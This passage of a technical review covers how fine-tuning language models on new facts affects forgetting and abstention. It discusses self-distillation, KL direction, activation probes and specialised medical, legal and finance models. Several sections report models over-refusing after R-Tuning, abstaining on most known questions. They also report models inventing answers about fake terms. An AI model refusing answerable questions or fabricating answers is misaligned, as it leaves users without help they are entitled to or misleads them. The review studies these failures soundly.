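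Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) avoids this by giving the teacher the answer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as teacher and student, but adds a worked example or source text to the teacher's prompt. The student gets only the question, writes a reply, and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of that reply. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters of 2025 from Wikipedia articles. With SDFT, the model got 89% of the answers right in every detail, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. SDFT took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

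These scores measure how well the model learned new facts. The researchers measured forgetting by averaging scores on general benchmarks after training the model on skills such as tool use. They did not test individual known facts before and after training, so the study gives only indirect evidence that SDFT protects them.

The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal for teaching facts. Researchers call KL(teacher‖student) forward and KL(student‖teacher) reverse. SDFT's theory uses the reverse direction, although the SDFT paper reports that forward worked better in practice. Tang and Yang (2026) tested both in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, using facts that no model could guess. They made 25 random tables, each assigning a digit to every pair of digits, and withheld five from the student while teaching them to the teacher. The student then trained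 on its own replies under the teacher's guidance. The table gives the student's accuracy on the withheld facts.

| Student | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 33.0% | 94.1% |

Forward KL gave almost the same results when the student trained on the teacher's text instead of its own, so the difference came from the direction of the KL. Real facts were no easier to pass on with reverse KL. Tang and Yang trained a teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026 until it answered 84.6% correctly. Its student's accuracy fell from 11.3% to 9.6% after training with reverse KL on the same questions.

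Tang and Yang explain that reverse KL hardly penalises a student for missing an answer it considers very unlikely. A small example makes this more precise. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer 0.98 and two wrong answers 0.01 each, while the student gives them 0.001, 0.6 and 0.399. The reverse divergence is large, at 3.9 nats, but the training signal it produces is misdirected:

| Answer | Push on its logit, reverse KL | Push on its logit, forward KL |
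|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.01 | +0.98 |
| Wrong, student gives 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.59 |
| Wrong, student gives 0.399 | +0.09 | −0.39 |

Reverse KL weights the update toward each answer by the student's own probability for that answer, so at first it mostly moves the student from one wrong answer to the other. Kaplan's penalty uses forward KL, but its teacher lacks the new facts anyway, and the student learns them from the ordinary task loss.

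Training on its own replies can also limit how much a student model learns when it starts out weak. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) found SDFT ineffective in unfamiliar domains. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's tool-use score from 52.6% to 35.1%, while the model's average on general benchmarks stayed at 66.0%. Their alternative also shows the teacher the answer, but it trains the student on the reference reply, using forward KL. This raised the tool-use score to 67.0% and lowered the general average to 64.8%. With reverse KL instead, the student learned less from recent news.

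### Teaching a model to abstain

SEAT can only preserve abstention that the base model already has, but other methods teach it. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) presented the sorting method described earlier, which trains a model to refuse the questions it gets wrong. They found that refusal carried over to other tasks and call it a "meta-skill".

Later tests found that it can carry over too strongly. An and Xu trained two models with R-Tuning on fill-in-the-blank facts and tested them on TriviaQA. Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 26.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 51.7% to 15.1%. Their other scores show where the answers went, assuming that no question moved from wrong to right:

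| Model after R-Tuning | Abstains on known questions | Abstains on unknown questions | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 51% | 73% | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71% | 97% | 26 |

Both models had learned something about what they did not know, but they lost most of their useful answers. Much of this loss may come from the change of dataset. *Purging the Gray Zone* used R-Tuning to train Llama3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA itself, and the resulting model had an F1 score of 77.3 for answering known TriviaQA questions, compared with 47.7 for An and Xu's copy. The two studies also differ in other ways, such as how they judged answers, so the training questions may not account for the whole gap.

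Mislabelled examples, such as correct answers that count as unknown because of their format, make over-refusal worse. *Purging the Gray Zone* proposes keeping only the quarter of the training questions that are clearest from the model's internal activations. On science questions, this raised the same Llama model's F1 for answering from 69.9 to 81.9, while its F1 for abstaining barely changed, from 58.2 to 58.5.

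R-Tuning can also fail in the other direction. In Shen's experiments with R-Tuning, the model almost never abstained after training on the contracts. Refusal rates seem to depend heavily on the mixture of examples. *KARL* (2026) argues that such training makes models memorise refusal patterns, and that each new model needs its own resource-intensive sorting of questions. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) reports conflicting results on whether taught abstention transfers between fields. It also cites evidence that full fine-tuning on refusals causes over-refusal and forgetting, and that LoRA reduces both.

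*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents Seal, a method that works on single tokens instead of whole replies. Seal adds a rejection token to the vocabulary. When a training answer does not fit what the model knows, the model can assign probability to this token instead of raising the answer's probability as much. According to *PRISM* (2026), the training loss also includes a term that discourages rejection where the model could have predicted the answer. During generation, Seal penalises continuations where the rejection token is likely.

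Huang, Feng and colleagues report that three models hallucinated less with Seal on six question-answering datasets. Seal is attractive for long replies because a model could be sure of a drug's name and unsure of its dose. But rejecting unfamiliar answers during training presumably makes them harder to learn, which would be a drawback for a hospital that wants to teach the model its new doses.

Other methods adjust the training data more gently. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers to each question and scales the training signal by how well the model knows the fact, while also encouraging the model to say "I don't know". Becker and colleagues rewrite the target replies to contain only claims the base model can consistently recall. This reduced factual errors and improved refusals, even though the rewriting removes claims instead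 of adding refusals. This method cannot teach new facts, so it suits the same teams as freezing does.

### What a small divergence can hide

A model's outputs can be wrong even when the penalty is low, because the penalty measures only how much they changed on the tested questions. On Kaplan's WeaklyKnown questions, for example, the base model answered about 15% to 17% correctly, and the self-distilled model about 13%.

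The choice of questions also limits the evidence. Kaplan's main test used held-out facts of the same four types as the training facts, such as which country a place is in. Gekhman's model had also lost facts of types that were absent from its training, and a penalty on the training questions might protect those facts less well. The Alpaca result is encouraging because the instructions covered varied subjects, but its factual questions also came from the Alpaca data.

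A fine-tuned model's divergence from its base model does not reliably predict how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, divergence measured on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit network and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation, and some methods with a larger divergence caused less forgetting. Both studies measured general abilities, so the link with individual facts could be weaker or stronger.

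Two models can even agree closely because neither is producing anything sensible. Forward KL equals the cross-entropy between teacher and student minus the teacher's entropy, which measures how evenly the teacher spreads its probability. If both models spread probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, the cross-entropy and entropy are large but nearly equal, so the divergence is close to zero. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) documents this in a student that trained on its own replies to science questions. Between steps 10 and 20, the divergence became small while the teacher's entropy on the student's text rose towards 12 nats, about as high as if every token were equally likely. The training would have appeared to be going well from the divergence alone, but recording the entropy and reading some of the replies can help catch this problem.

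## Measurements of internal activations and theories of the damage

Comparing outputs can show that a model has changed but not what changed inside it, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Activations can help researchers tell whether training erased a fact or only made it harder for the model to state, and why some new facts do more damage than others.

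### How to read an activation

A language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. The list at a given layer is the token's activation, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama3-8B. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by a matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

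Projecting an activation onto a direction reduces the activation to a single number. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, and the projection multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, a question about Paris gave (3, 1), and a question about an invented town gave (−1, 2). Their projections onto the direction (0.8, −0.6) are 1.8 and −2.0, so a threshold at zero separates the known place from the unknown one.

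A linear probe learns such a direction from labelled examples. It is usually a logistic regression,

P(known) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation, and training sets the direction w and the offset b. The researcher trains the probe on some questions and tests it on others, without changing the language model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, trained probes on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They took facts about real people, such as the birthplace of the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, and had another model replace each name with an invented one that suggested a similar background. Because Pythia's training text is public, they could count how often a sample of the names appeared in it. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and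 1,989 times, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

The probes read the activation at the last token of each name. In models with more than two billion parameters, they distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. They worked best just before the middle layers. Some of this success may come from the style of the model that invented the names, although the researchers tried to keep the two sets similar.

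Pythia's replies did not reflect the difference. The models usually completed a sentence about an invented person's birth with a specific place, although a vague phrase such as "his hometown" would have been safe. This is not an effect of fine-tuning, because Pythia has had no training in declining questions. But it means a model can answer carelessly even when a probe succeeds.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested whether a chat model uses such a signal. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found one direction active almost only on familiar players, films, songs and cities, and another active almost only on unfamiliar ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". A subject counted as familiar if the model got at least two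 facts about it right, and as unfamiliar if the model got them all wrong.

The researchers then changed the activations while the model was running. When they added the unfamiliar-name direction, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar subjects. Altering the weights so that no layer could write in that direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the familiar-name direction made the model invent details about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. These results are stronger evidence than a probe can give, because changing the signal changed the replies. However, the additions were about twice as large as the activations, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

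Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in a version of Gemma that had only been pre-trained, yet the same directions controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training had apparently connected refusal to a signal that already existed. If so, later fine-tuning could break the connection and leave the signal intact. That would fit Shi and colleagues' finding that 60 training updates restored much of a model's lost abstention.

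### SEAT's plots

Shen and colleagues' plots for SEAT suggest that fine-tuning can also disturb the signal itself. To make them, the researchers took Llama3-8B-Instruct's final-layer activation at the last token of each question and projected it onto the principal components of the activations for the 187 questions about nonexistent things. These components are the directions in which those activations vary most.

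Before tuning, the model knew nothing about the PISTOL contracts or the TOFU authors, and questions about them were clearly separate from ordinary factual questions. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, all three groups overlapped, although the model still didn't know the authors. The LoRA copy also lost much of the separation. In the SEAT copy, questions about the authors stayed separate from both the factual questions and those about the newly learned contracts.

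The plots are consistent with the replies, since the fully tuned copy never abstained. But a few principal components leave out most of the 4,096 dimensions. These components also describe how the 187 questions differ from one another, which may not be what distinguishes them from questions the model can answer. A probe trained on the tuned copy's activations could use every dimension to detect a remaining difference, so it would be a better test of whether the distinction had disappeared.

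### Why a large loss of abstention requires a shift

Shen and colleagues also derive a mathematical link between activations and abstention. Let h be the final activation for a question before tuning and h′ the activation afterwards. The matrix W turns them into the logits z = Wh and z′ = Wh′. A score S between 0 and 1 measures the tendency to abstain, for example as the total probability of all tokens that open a refusal.

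The derivation assumes that S changes smoothly, so that a small change in the logits cannot make it jump. For some constant L,

|S(z′) − S(z)| ≤ L × ‖z′ − z‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. The change in the logits is W(h′ − h), and a matrix can stretch a list only by some maximum factor, written ‖W‖. Therefore

‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖h′ − h‖

Combining the two inequalities and averaging over the unknown questions gives the bound:

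change in mean abstention score ≤ L × ‖W‖ × mean shift in the activations

For the score in the example, L is at most √2/4, or about 0.354. Suppose ‖W‖ is 10, a made-up value, and the mean abstention score falls from 0.96 to 0.10. The activations must then have moved by at least 0.86 / (0.354 × 10), or about 0.24, on average.

The bound is guaranteed to hold only if training leaves the output matrix W unchanged. Full fine-tuning can change W, so a model could stop abstaining without any shift in its final activations.

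### Why a large shift does not prove a loss

The bound limits how much abstention a given shift can remove, but the shift may remove none. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first, a, sets the probability of refusing to 1 / (1 + e^−a) and the second affects only the wording. A shift that changes only the second number leaves the probability of refusing unchanged.

| Model | Activation | Shift from base | Probability of refusing |
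|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 0) | – | 0.95 |
| Tuned A | (3, 10) | 10 | 0.95 |
| Tuned B | (−3, 0) | 6 | 0.05 |

Model A has moved further than model B but refuses as often as before. Model B has almost stopped refusing.

Measuring movement along a direction linked to abstention is therefore more informative, and Shen and colleagues also did this. When they trained with most parameters frozen, activations for the contracts moved far in that direction, while those for unseen questions hardly moved. Freezing more parameters reduced the total shift on unseen questions, but abstention was highest with 80% frozen, not at the setting with the smallest shift.

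Kaplan and colleagues found a similar case with lost facts. They measured how far the activations for held-out real places drifted during training, at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28 layers. Drift is one minus the cosine between the old and new activations, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

Drift reached about 5% within the first epoch regardless of how the new names looked, apparently because the model was learning the question format. It stayed there when the names were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee, which did little harm to old facts. Realistic names raised drift to about 11% and did about five times as much harm. Self-distillation kept drift near 5% even with realistic names.

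### Predicting the damage from the names

Kaplan and colleagues could rank their four sets of invented names by expected damage before any fine-tuning. They compared each set's activations in the base model's last layer with those for real cities. They also trained a probe to recognise cities and applied it to the invented names' activations near the end of the network.

| Names of 10,000 invented places | Cosine with real cities | Probe's probability of "city" | Later drop on real places (points) |
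|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The cosine is the more reliable of the two measures. Its ranking held at every layer after the earliest ones and in two smaller repeat runs, while the probe's ranking held in only one of those runs.

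In the runs with a million invented places, the researchers also replaced the real countries in the answers with invented names or random labels. The loss was still 38 to 41 points when the places had realistic names and about 4 points when they had identifiers, so the damage depended on the place's name and hardly at all on the answer.

Trials that use invented facts to estimate the effects of fine-tuning could therefore understate the damage. For example, random identifiers might cause a loss of two points where a company's real product names would cause a loss of ten. The invented names should resemble real ones as closely as the company's own names do, which a tester can check with cosines before training. The tester can also use this comparison to find the known facts whose subjects lie closest to the new names. Those facts are probably the most at risk, so they belong in the held-out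 set.

### A simple memory with Bergadena and Milan

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's knowledge as a simple associative memory. Each subject x has a key k_x, which is its activation, and each answer y has a direction u_y. All the facts are stored in a single matrix M, the sum of u_y k_xᵀ over every fact. The score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀ M k_x, and the memory returns the answer with the highest score.

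A training step on a new fact with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × [k_new · k_old]

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the model's current probabilities for the new question. The first bracket determines how much the step raises or lowers each answer. The second bracket is the overlap between the two subjects' keys, which determines how much of that change carries over to the old subject.

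Suppose training places the invented town of Bergadena in Greece, while the model currently gives Greece a probability of 0.1, Italy 0.6 and Spain 0.3. For simplicity, let η be 1 and let the answer directions be perpendicular and of length one. The first bracket is then 0.9 for Greece and −0.6 for Italy. With made-up scores for Milan, one training step has these effects:

| Step | Overlap with Milan | Milan's score for Greece | Milan's score for Italy | Italy's lead |
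|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| After training on Bergadena | 0.7 | 3.63 | 4.58 | 0.95 |
| After training on Loc_fcfb46ee instead | 0.1 | 3.09 | 4.94 | 1.85 |

If training then adds another Greek town just like Bergadena, Italy's lead drops to −0.10 and the model puts Milan in Greece. With places like Loc_fcfb46ee, the same error would take 13 more after the first.

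New towns in Italy push Milan's scores the other way, so when the countries are random, many of the changes cancel. The typical size of what remains is proportional to

η × √(N × mean squared overlap / d)

where N is the number of new facts and d is the number of dimensions in a key. The model forgets an old fact when this remainder exceeds the lead of the correct answer. Facts with small leads should therefore go first, which fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts.

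This account is hard to reconcile with the measurements, however. For a million random identifiers with a cosine of 0.45, N times the squared overlap is about 203,000. For 10,000 realistic names with a cosine of 0.71, it is about 5,000. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the realistic names. The account would give the correct order only if the identifiers' effective overlap were less than a tenth of the realistic names'.

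That is possible, because activations for very different texts often share a large common component that raises all the cosines. Checking this would require removing that component and measuring the overlap again. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative and use it only to predict which names do more harm. The account also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, although they measured the keys drifting.

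### Whether the damage is in attention

According to earlier research that Zucchet and colleagues summarise, a model recalls a fact in several steps. An early attention layer gathers the parts of a name at the name's last token. Feed-forward layers then retrieve facts about that name, and a later attention layer moves the relevant fact to where the answer begins. Fine-tuning could damage the retrieval, the movement of information, or both.

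Dang and colleagues found evidence of damage to attention. They measured Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention to a person's name just before the model produced the answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24. As the share of unknown facts of one type rose, this attention fell along with accuracy, and it fell more sharply when the training set had no known facts of that type.

They then tried to prevent the change by adding a penalty to the training loss:

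L = L_CE + 25 × L_KL

L_CE is the ordinary loss, and L_KL grows as the attention layers' outputs move away from their values before training. Training with both terms substantially reduced the losses on known facts of the affected type and on real facts from Wikidata.

Keeping the attention outputs stable evidently helps, but two side results indicate that it does not help simply by keeping attention on the name. On the Wikidata questions, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to the names fell further. The penalty also hurt a model trained only on known facts, which lost 3.67% of its accuracy and 9.21% of its attention to names, presumably because training on known facts normally increases that attention and the penalty prevented the increase.

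Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention patterns hardly changed while their small model was forgetting the people it had learned about. They also built a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons and no attention. After learning 8,192 random pairs, it was trained on new ones and showed the same quick forgetting and slower learning. They conclude that the damage is mainly in the feed-forward layers.

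Differences between the experiments may explain much of the disagreement:

| | Dang and colleagues | Zucchet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-1.5B, pre-trained on general text | 44 million parameters, trained only on invented biographies |
| Fine-tuning data | Questions and answers, after pre-training on biographies | More biographies |
| Attention compared with | A copy fine-tuned on known facts | The same model earlier in training |
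| Attention to names | Lower | Stable |

The choice of comparison may matter most. Training on known facts increases attention to names, so attention to names could be lower in Dang's model than in the comparison copy without having dropped below its starting level. Zucchet's method would classify that as stable. Dang's model also had to learn to find the name in a question, whereas Zucchet's continued training on a familiar kind of text.

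Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers caused the same loss as training the whole model, which gives some support to the feed-forward explanation. But attention can still change when its parameters are frozen, because it also depends on the activations it receives. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unfamiliar-name direction to a familiar name, later layers attended less to that name. Damage to the feed-forward layers could therefore reduce attention to a known name by making it look unfamiliar. None of these groups tested that explanation in a fine-tuned model.

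Damage can also spread through the wording of a question. Dang and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task with unknown facts, then tested them on variants of the task about people they knew:

| Wording compared with the training task | Meaning | Shared tokens | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 89% | 16.6% |
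| Different | Same | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording reduced the damage much more than changing the meaning did. A tester who rewrites every question to avoid the training format could therefore miss most of the damage. Some held-out questions should use the wording of the training data, and others should use the wording users are likely to choose.

### Limited capacity and the habit of answering

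Another possible explanation for forgetting is that a model has limited capacity, so new facts replace old ones. If so, a million new facts should do similar damage whatever the names look like. The small loss with random identifiers is good evidence against this explanation at this scale.

It does not rule out a limit at larger scales. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than eight bits, so the answers to a million such questions take up less than eight million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters. It also has to store the names, but it was probably far from its storage limit.

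Fine-tuning may also teach a model to answer every question, whether or not it knows the answer. Kaplan and colleagues argue that this would cause similar damage whether the training examples used realistic names or random identifiers, since both kinds always end in an answer. Their results are evidence against this as the main cause of lost facts. We can learn little from them about whether the model stops abstaining when it doesn't know an answer, because it knew the answers to all the held-out questions, and always answering does no obvious harm there.

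The habit explains lost abstention better than resemblance between names does. The parties in Shen and colleagues' contracts have random-looking names such as Wnzatj SAS, yet training on those contracts also stopped the model from abstaining on the question about Kevin Farrell, whose name looks nothing like theirs. Pletenev's model also lost its remaining refusals when the researchers added known facts to its training. The two failures may therefore need different remedies. A direct test would be to repeat the name experiment on a model that abstains and count its refusals as well as its correct answers.

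### What internal measurements add to behavioural tests

Internal measurements can help explain a loss that a behavioural test has found. If a tuned model gives a wrong answer but a probe can still pick out the right one, the fact may be recoverable without teaching it again. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for such facts in OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. For facts about rare subjects, the probes scored 84% while the models' own answers scored 54%. This 30-point gap suggests that the models had learned more than they could state, but it does not directly measure hidden knowledge because the two scores come from different tasks.

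Asking the model to check its own answers is less useful on unseen material, where checking matters most. OLMo 2 judged its answers correctly 83% of the time on material from its training data but only 49% of the time on unseen material, which is no better than chance.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a probe measures whether information is available in an activation, not whether the model uses it. Srinivas's models, for example, invented birthplaces for people whose names a probe could identify as unfamiliar.

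Some false answers also produce activations similar to those for correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors with no basis in what the model learned from errors caused by strong but misleading associations. For instance, a model might give the city where a musician became famous as the musician's birthplace. Activations for these association errors largely overlap with those for correct answers, because the model is recalling something it learned in both cases. Even the best general direction that Ferrando and colleagues found for predicting wrong answers in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of only 0.73.

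Fine-tuning makes probes harder to interpret. A probe trained on the base model can fail on the tuned model because the activations have moved, even if the information remains. A probe retrained on the tuned model can find the information in a new place, even if the part of the model that produces refusals no longer responds to it. A tester should report both results, using questions that neither probe was trained on.

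If the replies have become worse, the two probes can help explain why. If only the activations have changed, the tester should ask the model more questions about the affected subjects before concluding that it has lost anything.

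## Medical and legal models compared with the models they were built from

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the training data to test a particular cause. Developers have also released many models tuned for medicine, law and finance, and a tester can compare one of these with the general model it was built from by asking both the same questions. The results apply to models that people use, but they are weaker evidence about causes because the developers changed several things at once.

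### How PhantomBench is built

Jung and Gonen compared three specialised models with general ones using PhantomBench, their collection of 62,411 invented names. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are names of events, works and places.

To invent a term, their software replaces half the words of a real one with words from other terms or with blends of two words. For example, it blends "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" to turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It cuts words at common prefixes and suffixes so that the blends look natural. For events and works, it joins a phrase found in many real names, such as "Methods in" for conferences, to a rarer phrase from the same category, producing names like "Methods in Intelligent Human".

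The software then discards any name that appears in Dolma, a large text collection. Dolma's text ends in 2023, so a few of the remaining names may have come into use since. Two fluent English speakers rated a small sample and found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones. They found the invented event names plausible but vaguer.

Some of the questions ask whether the thing exists, such as "Is 'X' a real term?" Others assume it does and ask what it means, when it emerged or where it was discovered. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, treated 4% of a sample of invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but 73% when asked about a place connected with them.

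Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply was an abstention. Jung and Gonen compared its verdicts on 120 replies with those of four people, and Gemini agreed with the human judges at least as well as they agreed with one another. But the rule it applied can be too strict for medical terms. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so it is sensible to infer that "levamisole dermatitis" means skin inflammation caused by the drug. Under the rule, a reply that gives this explanation without a caveat counts as an invented answer.

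### Three specialised models

Jung and Gonen asked the medical models about 1,102 invented medical terms and the legal model about 725 invented legal ones. The table gives the percentage of replies that treated the term as real, averaged over questions about existence, meaning, date and place.

| Terms | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
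| Medical | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Legal | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

SaulLM abstained on only about 10% of the legal questions, compared with 36% for Mistral. With an average that low, it must have accepted at least 59% of the terms even when asked directly whether they existed. That minimum assumes it invented an answer to every question about meaning, date and place.

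Jung and Gonen conclude that specialised models invent answers more often than general ones. Their results support this for two of the three pairs. The exception, MedGemma, shows the largest change. Each model gave thousands of replies, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The medical and legal training text may not explain them either.

SaulLM, for instance, started as a version of Mistral that had only been pre-trained. Its developers trained it further on legal text, then taught it to follow instructions with their own examples. The Mistral model in the comparison had learned to follow instructions from different examples, so the gap in abstention could come from the legal text or from the instruction training. A controlled experiment would put another copy of the pre-trained Mistral through SaulLM's instruction training without the legal text.

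The original models also differed in how often they abstained. Gemma 3 4B abstained on only 10% of the medical questions before further training, which left little room for that rate to fall.

The comparison doesn't measure how selectively the specialised models abstain, because Jung and Gonen did not ask them about real terms. MedGemma may have become better at recognising invented terms, or it may decline more medical questions of every kind. Among the general models, those that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

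The main justification for using invented terms is the correlation, reported earlier, between abstention on invented names and on rare real ones. "Rare" means at most 15 appearances in Dolma, and "common" at least 500. Squaring the correlations shows that abstention on invented names accounts for about 57% of the variation in abstention on rare names and 10% for common ones. However, the 64 data points come from only eight models, so they are not independent. Jung and Gonen also left out legal terms because none of the real ones they had collected was rare enough. The correlation therefore supports the medical results better than it supports SaulLM's.

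An abstention can also mislead the user. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of those 23 contained something false. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", for example, Mistral replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. A sample of 64 is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that a tester should check the rest of a reply after finding an admission of ignorance.

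### Accuracy in medicine, law and finance

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of it tuned for medicine. When the models had to choose a medical term's definition from five options, the general model scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a gap that could be due to chance. When they had to judge whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon, the general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, while guessing would score 50%.

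The jargon gap is too large to be chance, but it seems to come mainly from medical tuning making the model more likely to answer "jargon", not from lost knowledge. Only UltraMedical was wrong on 368 words, and in 367 of these it had labeled an ordinary word as jargon. Only the general model was wrong on another 197, and in 196 of these it had missed real jargon.

UltraMedical was also overconfident, with more errors among the answers it rated most likely to be right. Fu and colleagues had found a related problem in models tuned on new facts, which became worse at predicting which questions they could answer. But Keng and Sun found that the parts of the network that did best at these tasks were mostly the same in both models. By adjusting how much each part contributed to the answer, they closed the gap with the general model. This resembles Shi's finding that a little training got a model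 to abstain again after it had stopped, since in both cases the tuned model still had information it was not using well.

Other comparisons have had mixed results on whether medical tuning improves accuracy. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that medical models tended to beat general ones at around eight billion parameters but not at 70 billion. One of the larger medical models it tested was built on Llama 3 and scored lower than Llama 3.1, a newer general model, so the difference in generation may explain the result.

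The same problem can affect comparisons of hallucination. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports a median hallucination-free rate of 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical models, although the two groups performed about equally well overall. Such studies often compare models from different generations, which weakens the gap as evidence against medical tuning. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), for example, tested recent general models such as o3-mini alongside Meditron and Med-Alpaca, two medical models from 2023. A gap between these models partly reflects two years of general progress.

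*MedHallu* (2025) found that general models were also better than medically tuned ones at detecting medical hallucinations. Detecting hallucinations is a different skill from avoiding them, and a model could be good at only one.

Fine-tuning a model for legal work can reduce false statements when developers design it to. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) reports that tuning improved the relevance of the statutes a model relied on by 37.13% and the truthfulness of its legal claims by 6.56%, compared with the base model.

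A model's accuracy on answerable questions is still a poor predictor of whether it will abstain when it should. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on picking the correct holding, or legal ruling, from a list. A small legal model tuned on 42,509 such questions scored 75.7%, but only 61.3% on a version that required it to abstain when no option was correct. General models have this weakness too. GPT-6 Luna picked a holding for 60% of the questions that had no correct one, with an average stated confidence of 91 out of 100.

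In finance, *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared several kinds of fine-tuning and found that financial training pushed a model's summaries towards standard financial narratives. Extra training on numbers did not reliably reduce invented figures. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested DianJin-R1-7B, a finance model built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on finding errors in financial documents. The model did better than its base model, but its F1 score was only 15.81 out of 100.

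### A model tuned on software documentation

Companies often tune a small model on their own documentation. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-2-7b-chat using a set of 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library. The tuned model correctly answered about 82% of test questions that closely resembled the training questions. Nearly half of these correct answers included details that were not in the reference answer.

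The researchers then checked in stages whether the model had learned 39 names of functions and settings in the library. Each name went on to the next stage only if the model had passed the previous stage for that name.

| Task | Names passed |
|---|---|
| Describe what the name refers to | 23 of 39 |
| Give the name that fits a described task | 9 of 23 |
| Pick the name from a list of five similar ones | 1 of 9 |
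| Explain its similarity to a function in other software | 0 of 1 |

The model correctly described 20 of the 23 names that reveal their purpose, such as cancel_job, but only 3 of the other 16, such as test_cache. It probably based many of its descriptions on the names. It answered one of the nine multiple-choice questions correctly, which is no evidence of learning because random guessing would get nearly two right on average.

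Llama 2 dates from 2023, and 39 names is a small sample. The researchers did not test the untuned model on the same questions or score abstention, so the study cannot show that tuning made the model invent more. It does show that a model can do well on questions like its training examples and still hold little information about the things those examples describe.

Porwal's model was trained for only four passes through its data, while Gekhman's was trained for 50 and learned every fact in its training data. If a company trains a model as briefly as Porwal did, the model may forget fewer old facts than the controlled experiments suggest, but it may also learn few new ones.

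### Reasoning training and abstention

Developers also fine-tune models to reason at length before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects abstention, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even though the training had improved their accuracy on answerable mathematics and science questions.

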